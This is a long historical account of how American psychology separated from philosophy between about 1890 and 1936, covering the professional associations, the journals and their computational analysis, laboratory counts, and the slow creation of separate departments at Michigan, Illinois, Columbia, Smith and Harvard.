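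A third group tried to keep the two subjects together. The Southern Society for Philosophy and Psychology met in Baltimore in December 1904 with Baldwin as its first president. Seven of its 36 charter members, including Baldwin, had belonged to the Psychological Association in 1902. Members heard a paper on an optical illusion and another on dualism, the view that mind and matter are two kinds of thing. The Southern Society never joined the other two philosophical societies, which combined into one national body between 1919 and 1927.

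Green and Chiacchia (2016), in *Bridge over troubled waters*, used the full membership lists of these four associations to map their members as a network and find the people who connected them. They ranked members by eigenvector centrality, which gives each person a score proportional to the sum of the scores of everyone they are linked to. A link to a well-connected person counts for more than a link to an isolated one. Baldwin, Edward Buchner, Frank Thilly and Christine Ladd Franklin, who worked on logic and colour vision, were highly central by this measure and in the researchers' reading of their careers. The ranking depends on who joined which associations, so it shows who could carry news and opinions between the groups rather than whose opinions mattered most. James had much less chance of a high score while he stayed out of the Philosophical Association.

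### Whether the philosophers left or were pushed out

Psychologists have usually said that experimenters lost patience with the philosophers and drove them out. Green compares this with the account of Daniel J. Wilson, a historian of American philosophy. Wilson agrees that some members wanted to be rid of the philosophers, but he finds that other influential members worked just as hard to keep the tie. He thinks the philosophers ended an increasingly unbearable situation by founding their own association.

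The membership figures support Wilson's account. An expulsion should have produced resignations, and there were very few. In the winter of 1902–1903 the Psychological Association had 135 members, eight more than a year earlier. Experimenters also joined the Philosophical Association, which is hard to explain if they had just expelled its founders.

But the older account is right about where the pressure came from. Witmer and Sanford both wanted the philosophical papers set apart, and the editorial that Titchener probably wrote expressed the views of discontented experimenters. Philosophers could see that a paper on Anaximander would get a cool reception. They also had their own reason to leave, since American scholars in many fields were forming specialised societies and philosophers did not yet have a national one. They most likely left by choice, after some experimenters had made the meetings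 less welcoming for work outside psychology.

Fernberger found that philosophical papers almost disappeared from the program once the Philosophical Association existed. In 1903 there were only twelve papers of any kind, as few as in 1892, although he thought the meeting's location was partly responsible. Theoretical papers on psychology also made up a much smaller share of the program after the first few years.

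It is harder to say how much philosophy there had been before, because Buchner had no heading for it when he sorted the Association's first 283 papers by subject in 1903. He put a fifth of them under "general topics", presumably including those on Bunyan and Anaximander. Buchner thought that philosophy had "lost psychology forever" and that both subjects were better off. The next year he became a charter member of the Southern Society, so he evidently did not object to psychologists and philosophers continuing to meet.

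### The membership rule of 1906

Until 1906 philosophers had little difficulty joining the Psychological Association. Fernberger writes that it admitted almost any respectable person who was interested in psychology and willing to pay. By 1906 it had about 200 members, and its Council no longer needed to recruit people from neighbouring subjects. After a year in which the Association elected 22 people, the Council announced how it would interpret the constitution in future.

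It recognised two qualifications, research and a professional post in psychology, and would now interpret the second strictly. A candidate who had done no research could not qualify by holding a post in a related subject "such as philosophy and education", or a temporary post such as an assistantship in psychology. The number of people elected each year dropped at once and took about six years to recover.

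This rule still admitted philosophers who had published psychological research, and it excluded young laboratory assistants who had published nothing. The Council was protecting the profession's standing as well as separating psychology from philosophy. The rule did not affect philosophers who were already members. In the same year, however, the Council asked for the power to drop, by unanimous vote, anyone who had not advanced psychology for five years or more. The members sent the proposal back, and nothing more came of it. Fernberger suspected that it was aimed at a few individuals rather than at philosophers in general.

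The Council largely controlled who counted as a psychologist. It alone could nominate new members, and Fernberger found no case of a business meeting rejecting a nominee. Until 1911 the retiring Council also nominated its successors. Seven or eight people could therefore change the practical meaning of "engaged in the advancement of psychology" without amending the constitution.

Later rules put more weight on publications and eventually required a doctorate. By 1930 the Association had 530 members and 571 associates, a lower grade without a vote. Fernberger credited the Association with doing more than anything else to define American psychology and establish it in the curriculum. He was a former secretary and had reason to think well of it, and his history gives no way to separate its influence from that of the laboratories and university posts that were multiplying at the same time. He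 did, however, consider every direct attempt it had made to control psychologists or their terminology a failure.

### Meetings with philosophers after the split

The two associations met together in 1904 and again in 1905, when they held the Harvard debate on whether psychology belonged with philosophy. The psychologists had agreed to meet with the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1905 only if the Philosophical Association met in the same place. They held joint sessions with the Western philosophers on ethics and on value in 1907, and met with both the Philosophical Association and the Southern Society in 1908.

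Psychologists also wanted to distinguish themselves from disciplines other than philosophy. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had put psychology and anthropology in one section. In 1909 the Council of the Psychological Association complained that this did not sufficiently recognise "the dignity of Psychology as science" and asked for a separate section, which it got. Psychologists could evidently want their own section without being hostile to the anthropologists they had shared one with.

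The last joint session with philosophers in Fernberger's list was in 1913, on "The Standpoint of Psychology", and its speakers included Creighton, Dewey and Münsterberg. After that the psychologists met with scientists, and once each with anthropologists and political scientists. A shortage of program time probably had as much to do with this as any change of opinion, because a session shared with philosophers took time from psychologists who wanted to report their own work. The 1915 meeting had 73 papers, so many that the Association set up a committee that could reject some, and in 1924 its program committee recommended ending nearly all joint meetings.

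### The first journals

American psychologists first published in philosophy journals. Hall, James, Royce and Dewey all wrote for the *Journal of Speculative Philosophy*, which William T. Harris, an admirer of Hegel, had founded in St. Louis in 1867. In Britain, the philosopher Alexander Bain started *Mind* in 1876. Green (2000), in *Introduction to Section II*, calls it the first English-language journal devoted specifically to psychology. For about eighteen months from July 1885, each issue had a section for empirical research, and most contributors to that section were Americans.

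Hall founded the *American Journal of Psychology* in 1887 to publish psychological work "of a scientific, as distinct from a speculative character". R. Pearsall Smith, a spiritualist and member of the American Society for Psychical Research, contributed about $500, although Hall apparently never meant to print anything on psychic phenomena. Hall had trouble finding enough experiments to fill the journal's pages. The only substantial article in the fourth issue was a study of the Greek philosopher Heraclitus that ran to more than 130 pages, and the eighth issue included a piece on symbolic logic. Other early articles, such as a series on stimulating nerve cells, were closer to physiology.

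Hall was stricter in his book reviews. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Distinguishing Experiment and Research From Philosophy*, he used them to separate experimental psychology from philosophical psychology, and attacked books by Borden Bowne, James McCosh and Ladd. Many readers approved, but his similar review of James's *Principles of Psychology* caused a lasting rift between psychologists who sided with James and those who sided with Hall.

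Psychologists also quarreled about who could publish. Hall ran the journal largely for people at Johns Hopkins and then at Clark, and mostly shut out Cattell and Baldwin. Psychologists elsewhere began to plan journals for their own universities, which James called "college tin-trumpets". In 1892 Cattell and Baldwin asked Hall either to appoint editors who could accept papers over his objection or to sell them the journal. He would not give up control, so they founded the *Psychological Review* in 1894.

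Hall responded with an editorial in which he seemed to take credit for the founders of almost every psychological laboratory in America, and James, Ladd, Baldwin and Cattell all published replies. In this dispute among psychologists, Ladd and James, who wanted to keep psychology close to philosophy, were on the same side as Cattell. The second psychology journal was therefore founded more because of Hall's editing than because of any disagreement over philosophy. By the mid-1890s, psychologists were also producing too much research for one journal to hold.

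### Psychology in the philosophy journals

Meanwhile, philosophers founded journals that published a lot of psychology. Paul Carus, a German living in the United States, started the *Monist* in 1890. Its first volume had three articles on sensation by the physicist Ernst Mach and one by the French psychologist Alfred Binet. Green suggests that the *Monist* may have been the most influential psychological journal in America in the 1890s. He bases this on the quality of its contributors, which doesn't show that American psychologists read it more than other journals.

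Schurman founded the *Philosophical Review* at Cornell in 1892. Besides Ladd's criticism of James and James's reply, its first volume included an article by the psychologist Mary Whiton Calkins on how ideas become associated, and a long study of pleasure and pain. Titchener, Cattell and Baldwin all wrote for the second volume.

Philosophers had a strong reason to want this material. In the British tradition of Locke, Hume and Mill, explaining how people perceive things and connect their ideas also explained how they come to know anything. Green argues that philosophers in this tradition saw the loss of psychology as a threat to philosophy's method, unlike the earlier departures of physics and chemistry. If psychologists took over the study of perception and belief, it was unclear what would be left for philosophers to study.

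Two more journals appeared in 1904. By then Cattell and Baldwin could no longer work together, and Baldwin won ownership of the *Psychological Review* in an informal auction between the two. He then founded the *Psychological Bulletin* with Howard Warren of Princeton and Charles Judd of Yale.

Cattell helped the philosopher Frederick Woodbridge start the *Journal of Philosophy, Psychology and Scientific Methods* at Columbia. The founders wanted philosophy and psychology to stay close. The Philosophy Documentation Center's *The Journal of Philosophy, Psychology and Scientific Methods* describes a journal that came out every two weeks and followed the model of a German *Centralblatt*, with short articles, discussions and prompt reviews. The contents of The Journal of Philosophy, Psychology, and Scientific Methods (1904) for 4 February show that the editors mixed the two subjects. Dewey wrote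 on logic, H. Heath Bawden wrote on the ideas of the psychical and the physical, and a discussion piece dealt with mental images of bodily sensations. The reviews covered a study of attention and G. E. Moore's refutation of idealism, the view that reality is mental.

In 1921 the publishers shortened the title to *The Journal of Philosophy*. By that time psychologists had several specialist journals of their own.

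### What the vocabulary of the articles shows

Historians have recently used computers to study the contents of these journals, beginning with Green, Feinerer and Burman's *Beyond the Schools of Psychology 1* (2013). The three wanted an alternative to the usual account of early American psychology as a contest between schools such as structuralism, functionalism and behaviourism.

Green, Feinerer and Burman (2015), in *Searching for the Structure of Early American Psychology*, applied the method to every substantive article in the *Psychological Review* from 1894 to 1908. They made a separate network for each five-year block. Every article was a point in the network, and articles with strongly correlated vocabularies lay close together, so two papers that often used words about vision would tend to be near each other. They then looked for clusters and read the articles in each cluster to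 work out which group of specialists it represented.

The researchers found that the specialties quickly became more distinct between the first block and the second, and that the number of specialties fell between the second and the third. They suggest two possible causes, both dating from 1904. Baldwin took sole control as editor, and James published an article that helped start the growing doubt about whether consciousness could define psychology. Because the two changes began together, the networks cannot show which mattered more.

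Green and colleagues then extended the study to 1923. Baldwin had left the *Review* suddenly, the First World War had disrupted research, and new specialist journals had drawn away some of the *Review*'s authors. Afterwards it had a clearer purpose as the main American journal for theoretical psychology. Psychologists had kept a place for theory in their own literature, even as less of it was presented at their association's meetings.

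Hall was almost the only professor of psychology in the country when he founded *The American Journal of Psychology*, so it is not obvious who wrote for it. *The Evolution of The American Journal of Psychology 1, 1887-1903* (2015) used the same method on the first fourteen volumes to find out. Hall had drawn on a variety of research communities. Many had vague boundaries at first and then separated into distinct specialties, while some topics declined and new ones replaced them. The early articles on Heraclitus and nerve cells are consistent with Hall taking what he could get from several fields.

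*How the launch of a new journal in 1904...* (Feinerer and Green, 2017) is the most relevant study of the split with philosophy. It compares the *Monist*, the *Philosophical Review* and Woodbridge's new journal between 1890 and 1913. The two older journals published a great deal of psychological material up to 1903, and then it almost vanished. The new journal attracted newer kinds of philosophical psychology, while interest in the traditional kinds seemed to dry up. The networks did not show the same work moving from the older journals to the new one. Feinerer and Green conclude that psychology was able to expand and that American philosophers had to redefine their discipline.

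The launch of one journal may not have caused the change, although the timing is striking. The Philosophical Association had given philosophers a separate meeting two years before, and the *Psychological Bulletin* appeared in the same year as Woodbridge's journal. Because the method compares the words in articles, it can show that philosophers stopped using the vocabulary of the older psychology, but not whether they had lost interest, had begun to discuss the same problems in new terms, or had left them to the psychologists.

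### The Association buys its journals

For more than thirty years the Psychological Association owned none of the journals its members relied on. When Baldwin left Johns Hopkins after a scandal in 1909, he handed editorial control of the *Psychological Review* and the *Bulletin* to John B. Watson, a young critic of introspection whom he had hired only months before. The Association had no say in the choice. Watson soon gave up the *Bulletin*, but he used the *Review*, a leading journal, to promote behaviourism, and in 1916 he founded the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*.

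Members were slow to change this. In 1909 Robert Yerkes asked the Association to contribute a dollar per member to a new journal of animal behaviour, and it refused, apparently because it did not want to subsidise private businesses. Two committees on the journals then failed to agree on anything. In 1922 a third brought an offer from Warren, who by then controlled the company that published the *Review*. He would sell all 110 shares for $5,500, or $50 each, plus some unpaid dividends. The Association would get the *Review*, the *Bulletin*, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, a series of monographs and an annual index of publications.

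The Association first had to incorporate so that its members would not be personally liable for the debts of a publishing business. It incorporated in January 1925 and bought the journals the same year for $500 down and ten notes of $500 each, raising its dues to pay for them. By 1929 it had paid $3,500, and Warren forgave the rest. Two more journals, one a gift and the other supported by a Rockefeller grant, brought its holdings to seven of the seventeen psychological publications listed in its directory. The Council could now appoint the editors, though Fernberger reports that neither it nor the Association had interfered with how they ran the journals.

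## From laboratories to separate departments

Universities separated psychology from philosophy more slowly than the associations and journals did. From about 1890, American universities quickly opened psychological laboratories, usually within philosophy departments. They took much longer to create separate psychology departments, and some did so only when their laboratories were several decades old.

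### Counting the laboratories

William Krohn, who ran the laboratory at Illinois, wrote *Facilities in Experimental Psychology in the Colleges of the United States* for the federal Commissioner of Education, partly to answer people who thought a psychologist needed only a colour mixer and a few models of the brain. He counted fifteen laboratories in use in December 1892 and at least ten more that other institutions planned to open within a year. He valued the American equipment at more than $30,000, far more than all the European equipment put together.

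Most of these laboratories were modest. Columbia's took up four rooms on the top floor of the administration building. Cornell's had six rooms, connected by telegraph wires so that an experimenter in one could time the reactions of a person in another. Psychology was not always housed or taught with philosophy. Chicago planned to house its psychologists in a new biology building, and at Denison University in Ohio the biology department taught psychology. *Psychology in America* (Greenwood, 2015) divides the laboratories of 1892 into nine for research, including those at Clark, Columbia and Cornell, and nine for teaching and demonstrations, including those at Michigan, Illinois and Wellesley.

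Garvey's (1929) *List of American Psychology Laboratories* is much longer and gives opening dates. Eighteen of its laboratories may have opened before the Psychological Association's founding meeting in July 1892, and a nineteenth, at the state normal school in Trenton, New Jersey, opened that September. But the eighteen include one at Johns Hopkins that had closed by then, one in Toronto and one in an asylum near Boston. Without these three, about fifteen laboratories were operating in American colleges and universities when the Association began.

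The number of laboratories then rose steadily. Noba's *History of Psychology* gives more than 40 in the United States and Canada by 1900, and Greenwood gives 49 by 1904. Garvey lists 52 with dates up to 1904, including one in Buenos Aires, which agrees fairly well with Greenwood's count. By 1929 there were over a hundred.

A few psychologists founded more than one laboratory. James Mark Baldwin started one at Toronto in 1890 and another at Princeton in 1893. Frank Angell started Cornell's in 1891 and Stanford's in 1893.

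### What Garvey's survey covered

Garvey, who worked at the University of Minnesota, sent a questionnaire to every American institution of higher learning that a 1926 directory listed with at least 1,000 students, and to smaller ones that seemed likely to have a laboratory. The questions covered when the laboratory opened, who first ran it, how much money it first received, and what research it first produced. About 65 per cent of the roughly 200 copies came back, or about 130 replies. Garvey filled some of the gaps from other sources.

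The dates are approximate. Garvey expected some to be wrong, partly because a few institutions would not let their clerks spend time looking up old records for a scientific study. Garvey dates Brown's laboratory to April 1892, but Krohn wrote in December 1892 that it had been running for only three months. For Pittsburgh, Garvey could say only that a laboratory existed by 1908, because Minnesota had no earlier Pittsburgh catalogue.

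The word "laboratory" also covered very different facilities. Wyoming's first grant was $50 and Iowa's was $175, while Newcomb College in New Orleans reported $65,000. Oklahoma State's laboratory did not work because it lacked equipment. A count of a hundred therefore overstates how many places could support serious research.

Garvey did not ask whether psychology had its own department, but a few replies mentioned it. At James Milliken University, one man taught both philosophy and psychology and had no time for a laboratory. At Manitoba, the head of the joint department replied that the laboratory would serve only undergraduates until the university appointed "a real psychologist instead of a 'philosopher'". Some joint departments evidently survived into the late 1920s, but these few replies cannot show how common they were.

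### Courses, doctorates and money

By 1904, according to Greenwood, 62 institutions offered at least three psychology courses, and psychology ranked fourth among the sciences in number of doctorates. He cites J. B. Miner's 1904 article on universities' changing attitude towards psychology and Camfield's later history of the profession.

This was a large number of doctorates for a small field. In *Statistics of American Psychologists*, Cattell put the number of psychologists in 1903 at about 200, or one in twenty of the country's scientific workers. There were about as many psychologists as astronomers, and seven of the twelve sciences he compared had more people. Unless the doctorate ranking covered a very different list of sciences, psychologists were training new researchers unusually fast. Some of the people on Cattell's list worked mainly in philosophy or education.

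The number of psychology doctorates continued to grow. Edward Buchner reported in the *Psychological Bulletin* (1913) that they averaged 13.5 a year over ten years and 23 a year over the next five, or about 250 in total. Psychology accounted for nearly one in nine of all the doctorates in the subjects he compared, and chemistry for more than a quarter.

Money and students were harder to get. Buchner also summarised a 1912 study by C. A. Ruckmick and Edward Titchener, which compared psychology's financial support, student registrations and hours of teaching with those of other subjects in American colleges and universities. They concluded that psychology, after 25 years of growth, "does not stand very high on the honor roll among academic subjects". Political science, education and zoology had overtaken it, though none of them was older, and philosophy was also doing better.

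Titchener ran a laboratory that always needed money, so he had a reason to complain. But if he and Ruckmick were right, psychology had not yet attracted the students and funds that a dean would probably consider before giving a subject its own department and budget, even though it was producing plenty of researchers.

Psychology's position improved over the next ten years. Griffith (1922), in *Contributions to the History of Psychology*, attributes this to new laboratories, textbooks and institutes and a growing number of trained people. He cites a count of 22 new American laboratories in a decade and a 1919 report by a committee on the academic status of psychology.

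### Michigan's laboratory under the philosophers

The University of Michigan had a psychology laboratory for 39 years before it had a psychology department. Raphelson (1968) reconstructed the history in *Psychology at the University of Michigan* from university papers and long interviews with psychologists who had worked there. Several had taken part in the disputes of the 1930s, so his account probably reflects the psychologists' view better than the philosophers'.

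Michigan had a professor with psychology in his title as early as 1881. Benjamin Cocker, a Methodist clergyman, was professor of psychology, speculative philosophy and the history of religion. He had no university training. He taught the older mental philosophy, and one former student recalled that it seemed very like religion.

John Dewey arrived in 1884 as an instructor on $900 a year and began to teach the new psychology. His 1887 textbook combined it with idealist philosophy, and he still held that every concrete act of knowledge involves an intuition of God. He became head of the philosophy department in 1889 and never taught psychology again, but he continued to support it.

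The next year Dewey encouraged James Tufts to set up Michigan's first psychology laboratory. Tufts had no special training in psychology and, like Dewey, made his name in philosophy. He collected equipment on the top floor of the old medical building, where students spent three hours a week on reaction times, colour vision and similar topics. When he left in 1891, so many students were taking philosophy and psychology that the philosophy department needed two instructors to replace him.

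George Herbert Mead, one of the two new instructors, took up laboratory work so that he could have a career while avoiding religious controversy. He had no objection to philosophy itself. A friend wrote in 1889 that Mead expected trouble in America if he expressed independent philosophical opinions, because the churches were so powerful, and that physiological psychology was "a harmless territory" where he could work quietly. His laboratory was not a great success. Mead once set fire to the walls while shellacking a brain, and one student remembered mainly the tedium of dissecting frogs.

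After Dewey moved to Chicago in 1894 and took Mead with him, the Michigan laboratory nearly came to an end. Two former students of Hugo Münsterberg ran it for a year each. The first, John Bigham, expanded it to two rooms and bought a good deal of equipment. The second, Edgar Pierce, left to manage a hotel in Boston. In 1896–97 the university put the equipment in storage.

Robert Wenley, a Scottish philosopher who became head of the department in 1896, left the psychology post empty until he could find someone with proper experimental training. In 1897 he hired Walter Pillsbury, a 25-year-old former student of Titchener, and let him run the psychology courses as he wished. But psychology remained a sub-department of philosophy until 1929, and the philosophy department controlled its staff, budget and promotions.

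During those years the psychologists gained control of almost everything else. At first, students studied psychology as part of a general philosophy course. When Michigan let students choose their courses in 1901, Pillsbury set up a separate introduction to psychology, and by 1925 it was one of the seven largest courses in the Literary College. Pillsbury also wrote papers with a physiologist, lectured in the medical school and sent his graduate students to courses there.

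John Shepard received Michigan's first doctorate in psychology in 1906. For his thesis he tested Wundt's theory of feeling, partly by observing a labourer who had lost a piece of his skull. Sixteen more students completed dissertations between 1919 and 1929, including Norman Maier's well-known work on reasoning in rats. Pillsbury insisted on chairing all the doctoral committees, so the philosophers seem to have had little control over the degree.

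Wenley, however, kept the final say on salaries, promotions and new appointments. Raphelson writes that, as expected, the philosophers did somewhat better than the psychologists under this system.

### Michigan's separation and the revolt that followed

Wenley died on 29 March 1929, and the university then made psychology a separate department with Pillsbury in charge. The administration of the Literary College initiated the change. Pillsbury, a mild man, had never complained about the union with philosophy or pressed to end it. Some philosophers told the psychologists that they had "taken the road to ignorance", but the psychologists were happy to have their freedom.

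Raphelson finds it remarkable only that the separation took so long. Michigan's psychologists had considered themselves natural scientists for decades, which helps explain why they welcomed a separate department, but not why they got one in 1929 rather than 1909. The timing had more to do with Wenley, who was powerful and did not want to give up psychology. After his death, the college could separate the two subjects without a fight and did not have to find one person to run both.

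The change moved control of the budget and appointments from a philosopher to Pillsbury, but his colleagues gained little at first. He ran the department without meetings, chose the members of every doctoral committee, and made himself chairman even when a younger colleague had supervised the student. Other department heads at Michigan worked in much the same way, and Raphelson thinks Pillsbury knew no other way to run a department.

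Michigan's new president, Alexander Ruthven, wanted departments to involve more of their staff in decisions. Pillsbury resisted. When a group of psychologists complained to the dean, John Effinger, he sent them away on the grounds that Pillsbury belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. After Effinger died in 1933, Carl Brown and Burton Thuma, two of the younger psychologists, complained to the new dean, Edward Kraus, who ordered Pillsbury to call a meeting.

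The meeting on 2 February 1934 began two years of argument that older members of the department later called "the revolution". In May the psychologists voted to set up an executive committee with the power to choose doctoral committees after consulting the students' supervisors. Pillsbury said little, but he announced that as director of the laboratory he would still sign the orders for equipment.

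In February 1936 the department adopted detailed rules. The executive committee, made up of the chairman and three elected members, would divide the department's money, adjust salaries, recommend promotions and hire assistants. Nobody could spend more than $50 without its approval, and the whole staff could overturn its decisions by a two-thirds vote. Henry Adams voted against all the articles about the committee. He had found Pillsbury's rule frustrating too, but he feared that Shepard would dominate the new system.

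Michigan's psychologists therefore became independent of the philosophers in 1929, but of their own department head only between 1934 and 1936. They had to fight harder for the second change, and even then they needed a dean to force it through.

The university cut its budget during the Depression and eliminated 69 teaching positions in 1933, but according to Raphelson these cuts did not hurt the psychologists. Having their own department may have helped protect them, although a subject with such large classes would have been hard to cut anyway.

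### Illinois, Columbia and Smith

Illinois separated psychology much earlier. SNAC's *University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Department of Psychology*, an archival guide that draws on the trustees' records, gives the dates. The trustees voted for a professorship of psychology in 1890, and courses began a year later. In 1893 the university moved psychology from the College of Literature to the College of Science to stress its scientific side. It also moved philosophy, economics and pedagogy for the same reason, so Illinois treated psychology as a science for eleven years before separating it from philosophy. The trustees formally established a department of psychology in June 1904.

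The new department at Illinois could not offer a full set of degrees at once. In 1907 the trustees approved a master's degree in psychology and allowed psychology as a minor subject for the doctorate. The university awarded its first doctorate in psychology in 1916, twelve years after the department was formed, whereas Michigan awarded its first 23 years before it had a separate department. Universities did not all establish the department and the doctorate in the same order, and a department with its own budget might still have to wait for the right to award doctorates.

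At Columbia, a psychologist came to run a department that included philosophy. Columbia University's *A Brief History* traces psychology there to an 1867 course for seniors in a department that covered philosophy and English literature. English separated in 1881, leaving a department of philosophy, ethics and psychology. The university created a professorship of psychology for James McKeen Cattell, and in 1898 it appointed him head of a department of psychology, philosophy and anthropology.

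Administrators had been reluctant to pay for laboratories, but Krohn reported that Columbia's trustees had given Cattell $2,500 for apparatus by 1892. Under Cattell, Columbia awarded more doctorates in psychology than any other American university, and psychology became a required course for undergraduates. A joint department could favour either subject, depending on who ran it. At Michigan, Wenley's power over appointments gave psychologists a reason to want to leave philosophy. Cattell had much less reason to want this at Columbia, because he headed the department.

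William Allan Neilson, the president of Smith College, a women's college in Massachusetts, made psychology a separate department about 1923, according to the college's *Celebrating a Century of Psychology at Smith* (2023). Maryjane Wraga, who chaired the department when the college published the article, calls the decision bold. It was early for a college like Smith, but Illinois had done the same nearly twenty years before.

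Smith hired several psychologists soon afterwards, including the German researcher Kurt Koffka in 1927 and James Gibson, who studied perception, in 1928. These hires may not have depended on the new department. The college created Koffka's research chair to mark Neilson's tenth anniversary as president, and a president who liked psychology might have funded it within a joint department too.

In all three cases with a known date, people above the department made the decision: the trustees at Illinois, the president at Smith and the college administration at Michigan. Official histories tend to record formal decisions, so they may leave out psychologists who had spent years asking for a separate department. But at Michigan, where Raphelson could interview people who had been there, at least Pillsbury had not asked for one.

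### How long separation took

The table gives Garvey's dates for the laboratories and counts the years from those dates. Most of the other dates come from Raphelson and the universities' own histories. "Disputed" marks a date on which sources disagree.

| Institution | Laboratory | First director or professor | Separate department | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 1887 (disputed) | James McKeen Cattell, professor from 1888 | Uncertain | Unknown |
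| Clark | 1889 | Edmund Sanford, director | Possibly by 1892 | 3 or fewer, if so |
| Michigan | 1890 | James Tufts, director; Walter Pillsbury, instructor from 1897 | 1929 | 39 |
| Columbia | 1890 (disputed) | James McKeen Cattell, professor from 1891 (disputed) | After 1898 | More than 8 |
| Cornell | 1891 | Frank Angell, director | Uncertain; part of the school of philosophy in 1892 | Unknown |
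| Wellesley | 1891 | Mary Whiton Calkins, director | About 1950 | About 59 |
| Illinois | 1892 | William Krohn, director | 1904 | 12 |
| Yale | 1892 | Edward Scripture, director | About 1925 | About 33 |
| Chicago | 1892–93 (in use by December 1892) | Charles Strong, director | Uncertain; Dewey chose the laboratory's director in 1895 | Unknown |
| Smith | 1895 | William Smith, director | About 1923 | About 28 |

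The sources disagree only slightly about the laboratories. Garvey dates Pennsylvania's to 1887 but says it was adequate only from 1889, and Krohn believed that all but one of the laboratories he described had opened since the autumn of 1888. Garvey also says Cattell was in charge at Columbia in 1890, a year before he moved there, while Columbia's history dates his professorship to 1892.

Five institutions have at least an approximate year for both the opening of a laboratory and the creation of a separate psychology department. The gap ranges from 12 years at Illinois to about 59 at Wellesley, with a median of about 33 at Yale. The laboratories all opened between 1890 and 1895, but the departments date from 1904 to about 1950. If a laboratory had set off a regular process that ended in a department, the departments should have appeared much closer together. Michigan and Wellesley opened the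 first two laboratories of the five but were the last two to separate. Harvard, which had a laboratory before any of them, kept its joint department until 1934.

Five cases are too few to say how long separation usually took, and universities with a clear date may not be typical. The lag also depends on the starting date. Michigan's 1890 laboratory was in storage in 1896, and counting from Pillsbury's arrival in 1897 shortens the lag from 39 years to 32. Even so, the lags differ too much between universities for errors of a year or two to explain.

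Local conditions probably account for most of them. A strong head of philosophy could keep psychology in his department, as Wenley did, and an interested president could separate it, as Neilson did. The number of staff must have mattered too. Michigan's psychology department had ten members in 1934. James Milliken University had one man for both subjects, so it had little reason to create two departments.

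### Why a separate department is hard to date

The most useful date for the separation would be the year psychologists began to propose their own budget and appointments, but many sources give a different date, partly because people used the word "department" loosely. In 1892 Krohn wrote of a "department of psychology" at both Harvard and Clark. Harvard's psychologists were then in a joint department with philosophy, so he apparently meant only the subject and the people who taught it. His phrase is therefore weak evidence that Clark had a separate department by then. The question may have mattered less at Clark, because its president, G. Stanley Hall, was a psychologist and could protect the subject under any arrangement.

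Another reason is that psychology could separate in stages. A historian could date its independence at Michigan to 1901, when it got its own introductory course, to 1906 based on the doctorate, or to 1929 based on the budget. Raphelson writes that psychology was practically working as a separate unit within a few years of Pillsbury's arrival.

Departments also tend to trace their history as far back as they can. The University of Pennsylvania's *Department History* begins with psychology's arrival in 1887 and credits Cattell with starting what is now the department. It gives no date for psychology's separation from philosophy. A later heading about a "new department" refers to 1958, when the university chose Robert Bush to rebuild the existing department. Columbia's history describes an influential psychology department by the early 1930s but does not say when the joint department ended.

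The dates for Yale and Wellesley are less certain than the one for Illinois because they come from a comparison in the Smith article. It puts Smith's decision two years before Yale's, 14 before Harvard's and 27 before Wellesley's. Since Smith made its decision in 1923, this would place Harvard's separation in 1937, three years too late. The article may refer to a later formal step at Harvard, or it may be wrong, and its implied dates for Yale and Wellesley could be off for the same reason.

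## Harvard, where psychology stayed with philosophy until 1934

Harvard had a psychological laboratory and famous psychologists before almost any other American university, but it created a psychology department thirty years after Illinois and five years after Michigan. This delay suggests that a laboratory and eminent staff were not enough to produce a department.

### From James's apparatus to Emerson Hall

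William James first taught a course on the relations between physiology and psychology in 1875, and he set up a small laboratory for it. CHSI's *William James*, a page from Harvard's collection of historical scientific instruments, calls it a demonstration laboratory, which suggests that James used it more to show students known effects than to discover new ones. Pattullo, in *History*, a short account by a former associate chair of Harvard's psychology department, says G. Stanley Hall's 1878 doctorate was in "philosophy and psychology".

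James opened a regular laboratory in 1891 in two large rooms of Dane Hall, where the Law School had once been. In *The New Psychology and Harvard's Equipment for Teaching It* (1893), Münsterberg described how the noise of electromagnets, tuning forks and hammering had replaced the discussion of legal cases.

By then James had handed the laboratory over to Hugo Münsterberg. James lost faith in psychology as it became preoccupied with experiment, but he arranged a major expansion of the laboratory before he left the field (Capshew 1999, *Interlude I*). He knew a good deal about Münsterberg before hiring him, because students had been moving between James and Münsterberg's laboratory in Freiburg since about 1890 (Blatter 2014, *The Psychotechnics of Everyday Life*). Münsterberg had wider interests than Wundt, and proposed experiments on children, sick people, hypnotised subjects and animals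 (Schmidgen 2008, *Münsterberg's Photoplays*).

Münsterberg came on a temporary appointment and became a permanent professor of psychology in 1897. The laboratory was already well known. Herbert Nichols, an instructor there, wrote in his magazine article *The Psychological Laboratory at Harvard* that it was the richest in any country and had more students of mental science than anyone had ever gathered in one place. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also described real research. In one experiment, an observer looked at a coloured light through a tiny adjustable hole while listening to a musical tone. How large the hole had to be for the observer to recognise the colour varied with the pitch and loudness of the tone. Nichols wrote that the people in these rooms worked in the same spirit as those in other laboratories of exact science, so they evidently did not need a separate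 department to think of themselves as scientists.

The laboratory grew from two rooms to eleven. Münsterberg (1906), in *Harvard Psychological Studies*, counted about a hundred investigations of human psychology by then, nearly all of them by graduate students. Each student spent half his working time on his own problem and the other half as a subject in four or more experiments run by other people.

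The philosophers had outgrown their rooms too. Münsterberg chaired the philosophy department for the five years it spent planning Emerson Hall, and in 1901 he wrote the letter asking the public for money. He wrote that psychologists needed a well-equipped laboratory as much as physicists did and that Harvard's lacked only "elbow-room". But he asked for a single building for all the university's philosophical work. By May 1903, the hundredth anniversary of Ralph Waldo Emerson's birth, 170 people had given more than $150,000, some to support the department and others to honour Emerson. That sum proved too little, and more gifts followed.

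The psychologists therefore got their new laboratory through a fundraising appeal for philosophy. The laboratory had 25 rooms on the third floor of Emerson Hall, with a large attic above. At Harvard, unlike Michigan, a psychologist ran the philosophy department, and he used the department's reputation to raise money for both subjects.

### The psychology doctorate of 1913

Harvard grouped its subjects into divisions, which could contain several departments. In January 1913 the Faculty of Arts and Sciences created a Department of Philosophy and Psychology within the Division of Philosophy and gave the psychology courses their own listing. The Harvard Crimson's *Resolutions by Faculty* also reports new rules for doctoral students who specialised in psychology. These students could replace logic and ethics in the preliminary examinations with subjects such as physiology and zoology. At least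 three of the six topics in a later set of examinations had to be psychological, and all six could be. Their thesis had to be in psychology.

The degree was still officially a doctorate in philosophy, and the Division of Philosophy administered it. But a Harvard student could now come close to earning the merely psychological doctorate that Münsterberg had warned about in the 1905 debate, only eight years earlier. Harvard's psychologists had won this freedom without separating from the philosophers, just as Michigan's had won their own doctorate.

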